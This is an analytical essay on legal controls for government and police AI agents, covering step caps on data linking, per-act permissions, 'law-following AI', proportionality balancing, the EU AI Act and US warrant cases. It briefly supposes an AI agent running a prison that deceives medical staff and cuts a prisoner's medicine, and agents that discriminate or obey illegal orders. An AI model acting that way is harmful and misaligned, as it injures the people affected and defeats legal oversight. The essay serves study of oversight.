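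Human decisions between steps can greatly reduce the number of people an agent reaches. Suppose an officer looks at the first 20 people, picks three for stated reasons, and lets the agent continue only from those. The second step then reaches 60 people instead of 400. If the officer again picks three, the third step reaches another 60. The three steps together reach at most 140 people, compared with 8,420 without the pauses. This is why the Court's factor concerns steps without human intervention and not the total number of steps. The pauses help only if the officer narrows the list, because if the officer approves all 20 names with one click, the second step still reaches 400 people.

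The formula also shows that a step cap can become too loose even if it stays the same. A program that compares only addresses might find five links per person and reach 125 people at the third step. An agent that also reads case notes and recognises faces in photographs might find 40 links per person, and would then reach 64,000. The interference becomes more severe although the legal limit is still three steps, so the threshold should rise too. Adding a single dataset, such as the results of a radio cell query, can have the same effect.

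A parliament could avoid both problems by capping the number of people whose records an agent may open, as well as the number of steps it may take. A limit of 50 people before an officer intervenes would mean the same thing however good the software becomes.

### Permissions for each act

Computer scientists and lawyers are working on permission systems for agents, although mostly for agents that serve consumers. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, propose three principles for agents that use websites on someone's behalf:

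- People who may use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent they have authorised. The agent has no entitlement of its own.
- Agents should identify their purpose and the person who authorised them, and websites should disclose how they treat agents.
- Websites should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm, and by the least restrictive means.

Under the first principle, a government's AI agent should never be able to open a file that the responsible official could not open. That is a sensible upper limit, but German law would set a lower one, so copying the official's permissions to the agent is not enough. An officer may be entitled to open any one of 400 files, yet an agent that opens all of them in a minute can interfere more severely with people's rights than the officer ever would.

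The third principle has to be reversed when an agent works for the state, so that the state has to justify the agent's access. Pattison and colleagues want websites to justify excluding a consumer's agent because they see such agents as a way to give ordinary people more power over large platforms.

The second principle fits the courts' model best. Before opening each database, an AI agent used by police could provide its own identity, the name of the responsible officer, and the recorded reason for the run. The database could reject any request that did not match that reason. The German judges held that the purpose of an analysis limits each matching step, and checking every request would apply that rule while the agent is working.

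*Law at the Speed of AI* makes this a general requirement, calling for a way to apply the law at the time of each act and as fast as agents act. Existing protocols provide some of the technical basis. The Model Context Protocol is a standard way to connect agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol lets agents communicate with each other. Neither ensures that an agent has legal consent or that its actions can be attributed to a responsible person, so a government would have to add those checks.

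### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Permissions limit what an agent can reach, but an official could still order it to do something illegal within those limits. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that developers should design agents for high-stakes work, especially in government, to refuse illegal actions even when the people they serve demand them. They call agents without this constraint "AI henchmen".

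Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. That would not work for a standard such as an identifiable danger, which depends on the facts of each case. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that language models can now read and reason about statutes and judgments directly. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that OpenAI's o3 model earned several A+ grades on law school exams in spring 2025, whereas a 2022 model had earned no better than a B. These results suggest that understanding the law is no longer the main obstacle, although exams do not test whether a model will contradict an impatient police officer.

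The argument for limiting government AI agents is that penalties for misconduct don't deter them. A human official who breaks the law may go to prison or be sued for damages, but an agent faces neither. *Law-Following AI* gives the example of an American prisoner who needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. The warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. He can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same, he can't sue the agent because it is not legally a person. If the state is immune from suits and the agent has deceived the medical staff, he has no one to sue.

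O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want governments to test agents before using them in roles where lawless behaviour would endanger life, liberty or the rule of law. They would bar agents that scored too low on following the law from these roles, much as the law bars certain offenders from public office. At the 2025 workshop of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, participants disagreed about whether liability is enough to control private companies' agents. According to the workshop proceedings, few disputed that liability deters a government's AI agents less than its human officials.

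This resembles the German approach, which also imposes conditions before the state acts because people seldom find out about covert searches in time to challenge them. The two approaches could support each other in the burglary case. If an officer writes "general suspicion" in the trigger form and orders a third step, an ordinary permission system may accept the completed form and continue, but a law-following agent could refuse because the entry contains no specific facts.

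*Law-Following AI* stops short of proposing a general ban on government agents because agents could improve public services, governments may need trusted AI systems to supervise untrusted ones, and foreign competitors might adopt agents anyway. Its proposal focuses on which laws should constrain agents rather than whether governments should adopt them.

The workshop participants noted that someone has to decide how strictly an agent should obey and whether it should follow a law's wording or its purpose. They warned that an agent might also learn to discriminate, for instance by refusing a request from a man that it would accept from a woman, because it has learned that men commit more violent crime. They also worried that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits. That concern is weaker when the law binds the state, because few citizens would complain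 that a police agent never exceeds its powers.

More fundamentally, a law-following agent can be only as restrained as the law it follows. Under Hesse's 2018 act, it could have run very broad searches without breaking the statute's terms. To avoid them, it would have had to apply the Constitution as well and anticipate a judgment five years away. Law-following design therefore works only if a legislature writes proper limits or a court insists on them.

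### Counting only the benefits the evidence supports

Courts have asked for little proof that a measure works, as in the cases on electronic profiling, Canadian passenger data and SyRI. This leniency could do more harm with AI agents, because a government can always promise that a more capable system will find more.

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose a stricter rule. If a measure's benefit depends on a conclusion about a person, the benefit should count in the proportionality test only as far as evidence supports that conclusion. They derive the rule from *Puttaswamy*, the 2017 judgment in which India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right and connected it to dignity and autonomy. The rule is their own extension of the judgment, which set no such standard for AI.

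An institution would have to present a "Validity Case" stating exactly what it claims to know about people, the evidence for that claim, and the limits of that evidence. It would have to show that the system measures what it is supposed to measure, that the evidence supports the relationship the system relies on, and that the results hold for the people and setting in question. If the evidence fell short, the institution would have to narrow the use, find more evidence, withdraw the claim, or reconsider decisions it had already made.

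If a police force's AI agent accurately predicts who will be arrested, that does not show it can identify dangerous people. Arrest records partly reflect where officers patrol and whom they stop, so the agent may have learned to predict police behaviour. The force could still claim a benefit that it can demonstrate separately, such as hours saved on paperwork.

Mukundan and colleagues also explain why more data may not help. If two explanations fit everything the system can observe, more observations of the same kind cannot show which is true. A car that often passes burgled houses at three in the morning could belong to a burglar or to a nurse on night shifts. Another year of number-plate records would not show which, but the hospital's roster might. The police would then have to justify getting the roster, since obtaining evidence to improve the software's conclusion can itself be an interference.

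Their account of trials is useful for agents. A successful trial is evidence only for the combination of software, staff and working methods that was tested. If detectives checked every name before the agent continued, the results would not show that the agent works as well without those checks. A police force that wanted to raise its cap on unattended steps from one to three would need new evidence for the larger search.

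This proposal would make the suitability step a substantive test and the balancing step less speculative, but courts would have to change their usual practice. A parliament could write the requirement into the statute instead of waiting for the courts to change.

### Harms other than the loss of privacy

An agent can do harm without learning anything private. It might cut off someone's benefits by mistake or treat one ethnic group worse than another. Critics can reasonably ask whether tests that grew out of a census suit such cases.

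Courts have considered other rights when reviewing software, such as freedom of expression in *Glukhin*, the right to an effective remedy in the EU passenger case and access to food in the Aadhaar case. On discrimination, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the risk becomes less tolerable the more an analysis can cause disadvantages that the Basic Law prohibits. It added that automation can also help prevent discrimination.

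Judges can apply the proportionality test to any right that a state measure restricts, not only privacy. But in the German data cases, the Court has mostly treated other harms as making an interference with privacy more severe. The complainants in 2023 also relied on their right to effective legal protection, but the Court did not decide that point.

Legislatures have not filled the gap. German draft laws would let the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police use automated data analysis. Rohrbach (2026) argues in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that they leave important questions about discrimination, human control and effective legal protection unanswered.

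Some controls in the first table carry over to AI agents better than others. Purpose limitation would do little for the prisoner who loses his sight, since the agent may have used his medical file for its proper purpose. A limit on tools could have protected him. If the agent could only draft an instruction to the pharmacy and a doctor had to issue it, the doctor might have noticed the forged note. A documented trigger would also help by requiring a medical reason before anyone stopped a treatment.

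Some dangers are harder to describe as interference with anyone's rights. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police officers and civil servants to cooperate, and that some of them may refuse. Replacing them with obedient AI agents would weaken this protection even if every agent handled personal data correctly. A court that reviews one statute or one search at a time has no obvious opportunity to consider that loss.

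## The case for fixed prohibitions instead of balancing

A parliament worried that AI agents would carry out orders that human officials might resist could forbid the state to use them for certain tasks, such as deciding whom to arrest. Supporters of such bans think that balancing permits too much. Their best argument is that balancing protects a right less as the software becomes more powerful, whereas a ban protects it equally however good the software gets. A search that hardly ever finds a burglar is difficult to justify, but one that usually finds him offers a large public benefit, and a judge who weighs that benefit against privacy may well allow it.

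Ulrich Kelber, a former federal data protection commissioner in Germany, wants clear red lines for police analysis software. Kelber (2026) argues in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat* that systems like Palantir's shift power from citizens to the state, and from the democratically controlled state to private firms. A statement published by the Humanistische Union, a German civil liberties group, describes mass biometric searches and comprehensive AI analysis as crossing a red line. In the same statement, the defence lawyer Lukas Theune calls it disproportionate to search every photo and video on the internet for a few people who need not be suspects.

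Theune's argument is itself a proportionality argument. Many red lines probably come about because people weigh the harm against the benefit, find that the harm is far greater, and want to settle the question so that nobody reopens it under pressure. The dispute is therefore partly about who should do the weighing and when.

### The objections to weighing rights

In the 2009 article *Proportionality: An assault on human rights?*, the Greek constitutional lawyer Stavros Tsakyrakis objected that balancing describes a moral choice in the language of measurement. Privacy and safety have no common unit, so a judge who says that one outweighs the other has made a moral judgement without defending it.

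The other objection is that balancing treats rights as interests like any others, so a court can weigh almost anything against them. In 1994 the European Court of Human Rights let Austria seize a film that mocked Christian beliefs, after weighing the film-makers' freedom of expression against the feelings of offended believers. Tsakyrakis thinks a court that takes rights seriously should first ask whether such feelings are a proper reason to restrict anyone's freedom. The same question arises with surveillance. When German police screened Muslim students after 2001, other residents may have felt safer, and a judge who counts every interest would have to count that feeling of safety.

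In *The Negotiable Constitution* (2009), Grégoire Webber argues that if a right yields whenever a competing interest outweighs it, its holder has only a claim to consideration. He would have legislatures specify who owes what to whom, and treat the result as binding. For example, the law might state that no police agent may open a witness's medical file, so that an officer can't argue for an exception in a particular burglary case, as he could if the witness had only a right to privacy that a grave enough case can override.

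Webber's remedy depends heavily on the legislature. Hesse's parliament spelled out its police powers in 2018 but included almost no limits, and a court applying a balancing test sent the law back.

Francisco Urbina argues in *A Critique of Proportionality and Balancing* (2017) that proportionality has a problem under either of two interpretations. If it means getting the most of two goods, it requires a common measure that doesn't exist. If it means reasoning freely about what is fair, judges get little legal guidance and nobody can predict the outcome. Urbina prefers legal categories that settle more of the question beforehand. People who build limits into software have a practical reason to agree, since they can program a database to refuse every request for a medical file but not to determine whether a request is disproportionate.

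### Alexy's formula

The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy set out the best-known theory of balancing in *A Theory of Constitutional Rights* (1985) and later defended it against similar objections from Jürgen Habermas. Alexy replies that judges assess how seriously a measure interferes with privacy and how important the gain for safety is, both from the point of view of the constitution. They don't compare privacy with safety directly. People can often agree on these assessments. For example, making tobacco companies print health warnings interferes lightly with their freedom to trade, while banning tobacco altogether would interfere seriously.

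Alexy expressed this as a formula:

W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The values marked 1 belong to the right and those marked 2 to the public gain. I is the seriousness of the interference or the importance of the gain, graded 1 (light), 2 (moderate) or 4 (serious). A is the abstract weight, or how much the right or the public interest matters before considering the case. R is the reliability of the factual assumptions, graded 1 (certain), ½ (plausible) or ¼ (not evidently false). The right prevails if W is above 1, the state prevails if it is below 1, and the legislature may decide if it is exactly 1. The grades double at each step because Alexy thinks a right's resistance grows faster as the interference becomes more serious.

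Suppose a parliament wants to let a police agent search all police files to prevent armed robberies. The judges give both sides the same abstract weight, so those weights cancel out. They are certain that the interference will occur and consider it serious (4). Preventing robberies is also a major gain (4), but the evidence that the agent would prevent them is only plausible (½). W is then 4 / (4 × ½) = 2, so the law fails.

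The government replies that the agent immediately discards the data on everyone it doesn't flag. If the judges accept this and call the interference moderate, W falls to 2 / (4 × ½) = 1, which leaves the choice to parliament. If a police trial also convinces them that the gain is certain, W falls to 2 / (4 × 1) = ½, and the state wins. The table gives all the results for a major gain.

| Interference | Gain certain | Gain plausible | Gain not evidently false |
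|---|---|---|---|
| Serious (4) | 1: tie | 2: right prevails | 4: right prevails |
| Moderate (2) | ½: state prevails | 1: tie | 2: right prevails |
| Light (1) | ¼: state prevails | ½: state prevails | 1: tie |

Changing two grades by one step each has turned a win for the right into a win for the state, although the agent and the files are the same. Courts disagree about such grades. The English judges in *Bridges* and their German counterparts, for example, disagree about whether small effects on many people add up. Most of the moral argument is about the grades, but the formula takes them as given, so it can't be used to decide which judges are right.

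This doesn't prove that the grades are arbitrary, because any rule with categories, including a fixed prohibition, produces sudden changes at the boundary. For example, whether the EU's exclusion of self-learning systems covers a model frozen last week may depend on a few words in a judgment. The formula also makes clear what each side has to argue about. Opponents of the robbery law should ask whether discarding data makes the search less intrusive, and whether the trial tested the same agent with the same staff.

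The top row of the table is a problem for critics who think that rights always lose. On this scale, a right that suffers a serious interference never loses to a gain of equal abstract weight, and the state can at best tie. But a government that says lives are at stake can also dispute the abstract weights. If the judges give life twice the weight of privacy, a gain that is certain to occur turns the tie into 4 / (4 × 2) = ½, and privacy loses.

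Germany's Federal Constitutional Court weighs a type of measure and turns the result into a condition, such as an identifiable danger, that the police then have to meet. Neither the Court nor the police calculate with Alexy's formula, but his theory describes the same process, in which balancing two principles produces a rule for cases of that kind. The objection that balancing leaves everything open therefore applies less to the German thresholds than to judges who weigh each search afresh. It still applies to how the Court chose the thresholds, and to any future government's request for a lower one.

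### Three dozen repairs

Critics can also point to Bäuerle's count of almost three dozen earlier rulings in which the Federal Constitutional Court asked for changes to a data power instead of rejecting it. A government that loses this way knows roughly what to change before it tries again.

The count could mean that the judges are unwilling to prohibit these tools, or that most of the tools are acceptable with enough restrictions. It also doesn't show how much the fixes changed. While Hesse rewrote its law, for instance, its police could keep the platform but could not run precautionary analyses on data from phone taps, undercover investigators or informants, which came close to a prohibition for the people in those files.

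The Court does prohibit some things absolutely. No public interest, however weighty, justifies targeting the core of private life. In 2006 the Court held that the air force may not shoot down a hijacked plane with innocent passengers on board, because the state would be using their deaths as a means of saving others. In its 2010 ruling on telecommunications data, it said that the state may not record everything citizens do in exercising their freedom.

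Such limits are very hard to remove. The protection of the core of private life rests on the principle of human dignity, and under the Basic Law even a constitutional amendment may not affect that principle. In practice, only the Court could loosen the rule, by defining the core more narrowly.

The definition of the core is already narrow, since it excludes conversations about a specific crime. The protection is also weaker for computers than for bedrooms. Under the 2016 judgment, a remote search may copy intimate material when this is unavoidable, provided that an independent body screens the data before the police use them. If that body gave the screening to an AI agent, software would read a person's diary in order to keep people from reading it. The judges did not have to decide whether this would protect the core or violate it.

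The ban on analysing personal data without any grounds is also absolute, but it is easy to satisfy. It rules out an agent that searches police files for anything odd. Once officers have a relevant fact, the outcome depends on the graded thresholds again.

### What the AI Act forbids

Article 5 of the AI Act is the most prominent attempt to write fixed prohibitions for AI into law. The table lists the prohibitions that matter most to governments.

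| Forbidden use | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|
| Scoring people over time by their social behaviour or personality | Scores whose consequences stay within the original context and are justified and proportionate |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits | Supporting an official's assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime |
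| Building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or camera footage | Targeted collection of images |
| Using biometric data to infer someone's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering biometric datasets that the police acquired lawfully |
| Live biometric identification in public places for law enforcement | Searching for certain victims and missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding suspects in listed serious crimes |

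The last row shows how hard it is to exclude balancing from a prohibition. Before the police use live facial recognition under one of the exceptions, they must consider how serious and likely the harm would be without it, and how using it would affect the rights of everyone concerned. A court or an independent authority must then find the use necessary and proportionate. In urgent cases the police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. The best-known prohibition in the Act therefore contains a proportionality test, though only for a short list of situations.

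Each of the other rows depends on a single word. An agent that rated every resident's likelihood of burglary from age, address and debts would break the rule on predicting crime. If it rated only people whose cars had passed the sites of several break-ins, the police would say they had an objective fact and the prediction no longer rested "solely" on a profile. A lawyer for someone on that list, such as a night-shift nurse, would disagree. The ban on live identification doesn't cover an agent that searches the recordings the next morning. The Act treats that search as high-risk and attaches conditions to it.

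The police analysis tools that Pfeffer classes as high-risk also fall into this permitted category, and the Act's requirements for them include risk management, logs and human oversight. Software that helps authorities decide on essential public benefits is on the high-risk list too. The Act does not apply to systems that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so an intelligence service's AI agent may be exempt from both the conditions and the prohibitions. Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined.

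Only the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can amend the Act to change the prohibitions. The European Commission has to review the prohibitions every year but can only propose changes. However, it can change the high-risk list itself unless Parliament or the Council objects.

Adding or removing a ban is slow. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the prohibitions began to apply on 2 February 2025. A new kind of misuse could spread for years before it was banned, but a minister who found a ban inconvenient could not quickly remove it either. The Act's conditions on high-risk uses proved less secure. The 2024 Act set August 2026 as the date for most of them, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing and benefits, while leaving the prohibitions unchanged.

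### The American warrant requirement

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches. The police need a warrant for most searches of private places and records. A judge may issue one only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime and the warrant specifies what the police may search. The rule depends on whether the police are conducting a search, and it doesn't become stricter or looser with the severity of the interference.

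In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court applied this rule to records showing which phone masts a suspect's phone had used. Earlier decisions had held that people give up their privacy in information they hand to a company, such as a bank. The Court refused to extend those decisions to records that trace nearly all of a person's movements and that phone users can't avoid creating.

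The next case began with a robbery at a credit union in Virginia in May 2019. The police had footage of a man who seemed to be talking on a phone, but they didn't know his name. They obtained a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to search its location records for every phone near the scene. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Google first produced anonymised data on all phones within 150 metres during one hour. Officers narrowed the list and received two hours of movements for the remaining phones, including movements outside the 150-metre radius. They then narrowed it again and received the identities of three people, among them Okello Chatrie, who was charged with the robbery.

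According to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), the central issue was whether *Carpenter*, which concerned days or months of data, extends to a few hours. The government argued that collecting so little data was not a search. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the Fourth Amendment's protection has never depended on whether an intrusion "goes too far". Six judges held that *Carpenter* does extend to a few hours of data, and three dissented (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

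This is close to what Urbina wants from a legal category. An officer who needs someone's phone location, whether for an hour or a year, must go to a judge and doesn't have to estimate how severe the interference is. But the difficult judgement has only moved to the question of what counts as a search. The Court decides this by asking whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy, and its members split over the answer.

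The rule also forbids less than it may seem to. Macdonald (2026) points out in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail* that the ruling doesn't ban police access to location histories. The majority didn't decide whether this warrant was good enough, and the law firm Paul, Weiss notes that lower courts must now consider whether it met the requirements of probable cause and particularity. That is a hard question when a search starts from a place and covers everyone who was there. The trial judge had found that the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment but still admitted the evidence, because the officers had relied on it in good faith.

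The warrant rule's main weakness for AI agents is that it mostly governs how the police obtain data. Once the police lawfully hold records, they generally don't need another warrant to let software link those records with everything else on file. The German ruling of 2023 is about this linking. An agent that found Chatrie's name in a lawful dataset and then worked through his contacts in ten police databases might never conduct a "search" in the constitutional sense.

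A warrant requirement also does not help someone whose benefits an algorithm cuts. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid funds fell from $130,000 to $72,000 when a contractor introduced a proprietary algorithm. She won under the constitutional guarantee of due process, rather than the warrant requirement, because the contractor could not show what standards the software applied.

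Congress can't abolish the warrant requirement. That would take a constitutional amendment, with two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states in favour, or a change of mind by the Supreme Court. The drawback of this stability is delay. Seven years passed between the robbery and the ruling. *Chatrie v United States*, by the law firm Versus Texas, notes that Google changed how Location History works in the meantime. This altered what the police could obtain before the judges had decided whether they needed a warrant for it.

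### Limits set by the supplier

Companies that sell AI to governments can also write prohibitions into their contracts. The American military began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept two bans that required no balancing, one on lethal autonomous warfare and one on mass surveillance of Americans.

The conflict moved quickly, according to court record dates in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Department of War (as the Defense Department now calls itself), ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared its products a supply chain risk, and three days later the Department ordered their removal within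 180 days.

The consequences went beyond lost military contracts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military. Michigan Public reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Canadian Lawyer reports in *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* that xAI had also accepted the Pentagon's demands.

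The government had a serious argument. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Voters can't remove a company's directors, and commanders need to know that their software will work during an operation. A Pentagon spokesman said the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal.

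If so, the ban on surveillance would have changed little for the Department, except that a company might have had a say in what counts as mass surveillance. The definition matters because American law leaves much analysis of existing data unregulated, so a search can be lawful and still be one that Anthropic meant to exclude. The civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) filed a brief supporting Anthropic that described how much data the Department and other agencies collect and the dangers of applying AI tools to it.

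Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic challenged the government's measures in two courts, and the rulings conflict. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin thought it unlikely that the Pentagon feared sabotage, since it kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other statute. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

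The statute defines a supply chain risk in terms of sabotage and manipulation, and the D.C. Circuit judges disagreed about whether that requires bad intent. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority considered only what the company does, not why. Judge Henderson objected in dissent that the law was not meant for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". On the majority's reading, any supplier that openly enforces a limit the Department finds unreasonable may count as a security risk, which could discourage other companies from setting such limits.

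In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree.

Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not secure the two bans. The lawsuits are about whether the government may penalise a supplier for insisting on limits, and winning them would not oblige the Department to buy software with limits. The people the surveillance ban was meant to protect are not parties to the contract and could not enforce it. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it compared the "risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the military's need for AI during a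 war. Anthropic could also have dropped either ban at any time, and it had already relaxed other terms.

If Congress wrote the same two bans into a statute, a secretary of war could not get rid of them by changing suppliers, and a company could not give them up to win a contract. The next Congress could repeal them, but only by a public vote.

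## The case that the courts' thresholds are too strict

Many police officers, interior ministers and even some constitutional judges think the German thresholds for analysing data are too strict. Their main complaint is that officers must have facts that point to a danger before they may use the software that could have found those facts.

### Connections that nobody noticed

The German detectives' union, BDK (2026), argues that investigators usually have the information they need but can't link it. Offenders plan and commit crimes digitally, divide the work among themselves and operate across borders. Almost every kind of offence now leaves digital traces, which end up in different formats and separate systems. A phone number in one case file may mean nothing to a detective until somebody notices it in another. Investigators also can't read everything, because a single radio cell query brings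 in so much data.

Hesse's lawmakers cited the neo-Nazi NSU, which killed ten people between 2000 and 2007. The example is weaker than it looks, because the police knew that the same pistol had killed nine of the victims and still looked for years among the victims' families and in organised crime for the killers. The intelligence services had informants close to the group, but Hesse's platform doesn't use the domestic intelligence service's files.

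The attack on the Magdeburg Christmas market in December 2024 is a better example. According to heise online's *Federal government's symbolic policy conceals enforcement deficits*, the case involved more than 100 documented reports, and the overall threat was hard to assess because they were spread across authorities and states. Software could have brought them together. But the reports concerned a known man, and the Federal Constitutional Court is most lenient toward searches that start from one person's name.

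The detectives' union, BDK, also blames the police's own technology, and a lower threshold would not make incompatible databases work together. A programme to harmonise German police IT began about ten years ago, but BDK considers its goal only partly achieved.

### Whether analysis is milder than collection

Justice Haas made the legal argument in her 2006 dissent, when Germany's Federal Constitutional Court voted 6–2 to overturn the lower courts' approval of the search for terrorist sleepers. Haas considered the interference minor because the students had already disclosed the data, other offices already held them, and anyone could learn a student's sex, address or subject by asking around. In her view, people whose records the software deleted at once suffered no interference.

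She also rejected, as the English judges in *Bridges* later would, the idea that a search becomes more severe when it covers more people. She argued that a huge pool protects the people in it, because officers notice individuals only once the software has reduced the list to a few dozen. She accused the majority of contradicting itself by counting the search as more severe both because it intimidates people and because they don't know about it.

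Haas argued more broadly that security makes freedom possible. Someone who fears a bomb will avoid trains and crowds. A search that makes attacks less likely therefore gives some freedom back to everyone, including the people whose data the police compare. She thought a comparison lasting seconds was much less likely to change anyone's behaviour.

The Court has since moved further from Haas in its rulings on number plates and police data analysis. Her comparison is still persuasive for a suspect, since linking ten files about him intrudes less than bugging his home. It is much less persuasive for the witnesses and crime victims in the same files, because the police would probably not intrude on them at all without the data analysis.

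### A threshold that comes too late

The search for sleepers took 20 months. The state's police law required an imminent danger, meaning that harm had begun or was almost certain to occur very soon. Haas pointed out that such a long search could never finish in time to prevent that harm. She thought it would probably also be too slow under the majority's lower threshold of a specific danger.

Haas preferred a sliding scale, on which the police need less certainty as the feared harm becomes greater. The majority accepted the scale but held that a mere possibility of harm was never enough. In autumn 2001, the police in North Rhine-Westphalia knew of 42 people they regarded as supporters or contacts of Osama bin Laden's network, and two of the 11 September attackers had lived there. Haas found this evidence sufficient, while the majority found it too vague to show that anyone was preparing an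 attack in Germany.

Faster software would address only one of Haas's two objections. An AI agent might do in an hour what took 20 months in 2001, so police who waited for evidence of a danger would have far more time to act on the results. Her other objection was that police use profiling when they don't know whom to look for, so it makes no sense to require a link between a person and the danger before a search meant to discover that link.

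The Court has since partly met this objection. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil rights group that brought the 2023 case, points out that the Court has relaxed the conditions where the law itself restricts the analysis. The police still can't use powerful software to search everyone's data without a lead.

The search after 2001, the best-known German attempt of this kind, found no sleepers, which makes it hard to assume that a lower threshold would have saved lives. That result isn't conclusive, because there may have been no sleepers to find and current software is far better.

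### Judges who write security law

The dissenters also asked who should set the threshold. Haas wanted the Court to show restraint, because parliament answers directly to voters and can correct a mistake with a simple majority. Once the judges derive a threshold from the constitution, an ordinary statute can't lower it even if the threat changes. Haas thought this left the state "largely defenceless" in an important field.

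Two judges took up the argument in 2016, when the Court reviewed the covert powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office. *Separate Opinion of Justice Eichberger* accepts that many of the majority's safeguards make sense but denies that the constitution requires them in exactly that form. One such safeguard is the rule that auditors must check the agency at least about every two years. Eichberger would have told parliament how much protection to provide and let it choose the means. He also thought predicting how terrorist threats develop is parliament's job.

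Justice Schluckebier went further, objecting that the majority had put its own design ahead of the elected legislature's, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against investigatory powers of the Federal Criminal Police Office* (2016). He feared that requiring an independent body to screen recordings from bugged homes before investigators could use them would cause delays when an attack was close. He was also troubled by the limits on reusing data. If officers lawfully tap a phone and learn of a different crime that isn't serious enough to permit reuse, the state must deliberately "look away", which puts protecting the caller's data ahead of protecting the victim. Finally, he predicted that adding clauses to an already overlong statute would make it harder to understand, although the Court demands clarity.

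Some academics share part of this concern. A review of the Court's work, published on the blog I-CONnect, notes that the law's drafters had already tried to follow earlier judgments in great detail, but the Court still struck down parts of the law and added more precise requirements in over 360 paragraphs. The reviewers warn that such case law could leave even a well-meaning parliament unable to comply.

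The dissenters are right that a two-year audit cycle is a choice and that three years might be enough. But a simple parliamentary majority is a weak safeguard for people who never learn that the police searched their data, because they have no reason to complain to their representatives. Parliaments have also used their freedom poorly, as Hesse's did in 2018, when it already had the 2016 judgment.

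The 2023 ruling comes closer to what Eichberger wanted because it leaves parliament more choice. But it also leaves legislators unsure whether a law is strict enough, and they would be even less sure if the Court wrote in less detail.

Others doubt that the Court is strict at all. Spiecker genannt Döhmann (2016), in *Bundesverfassungsgericht kippt BKA-Gesetz*, called the 2016 judgment another "yes, but" decision and asked whether it was a Pyrrhic victory for civil liberties. Bavaria's interior minister read the 2023 judgment in a similar way. Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reports that on the day of the judgment he stressed that a constitutional design was "expressly possible" and promised to follow the Court's conditions.

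### Open wording and opponents who use AI

The federal government's 2026 bills would give national police forces powers to analyse data and search the internet for faces. On 21 September, the Bundestag's interior committee heard eight experts on the bills. Köver (2026), in *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig*, reports that Martina Link, vice-president of the Federal Criminal Police Office, called the powers up to date and welcomed their technology-neutral wording.

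The case for such wording is that software changes faster than statutes. A first attempt to grant similar powers failed in 2024, and the government did not present new plans until April 2026. By then, a law that named the techniques of 2024 would have been out of date, and officers might have had to wait years for permission to use a more accurate tool.

Under the Court's case law, however, open wording makes the conditions stricter. A police force is therefore unlikely to get a law that both covers any future AI agent and sets a low threshold. Markus Löffelmann, a law professor at the federal university for public administration, told the committee that automated analysis was probably the most powerful instrument the legislature had considered in 25 years and that the rules still needed basic work. According to Köver, almost all the experts except the police representatives wanted changes.

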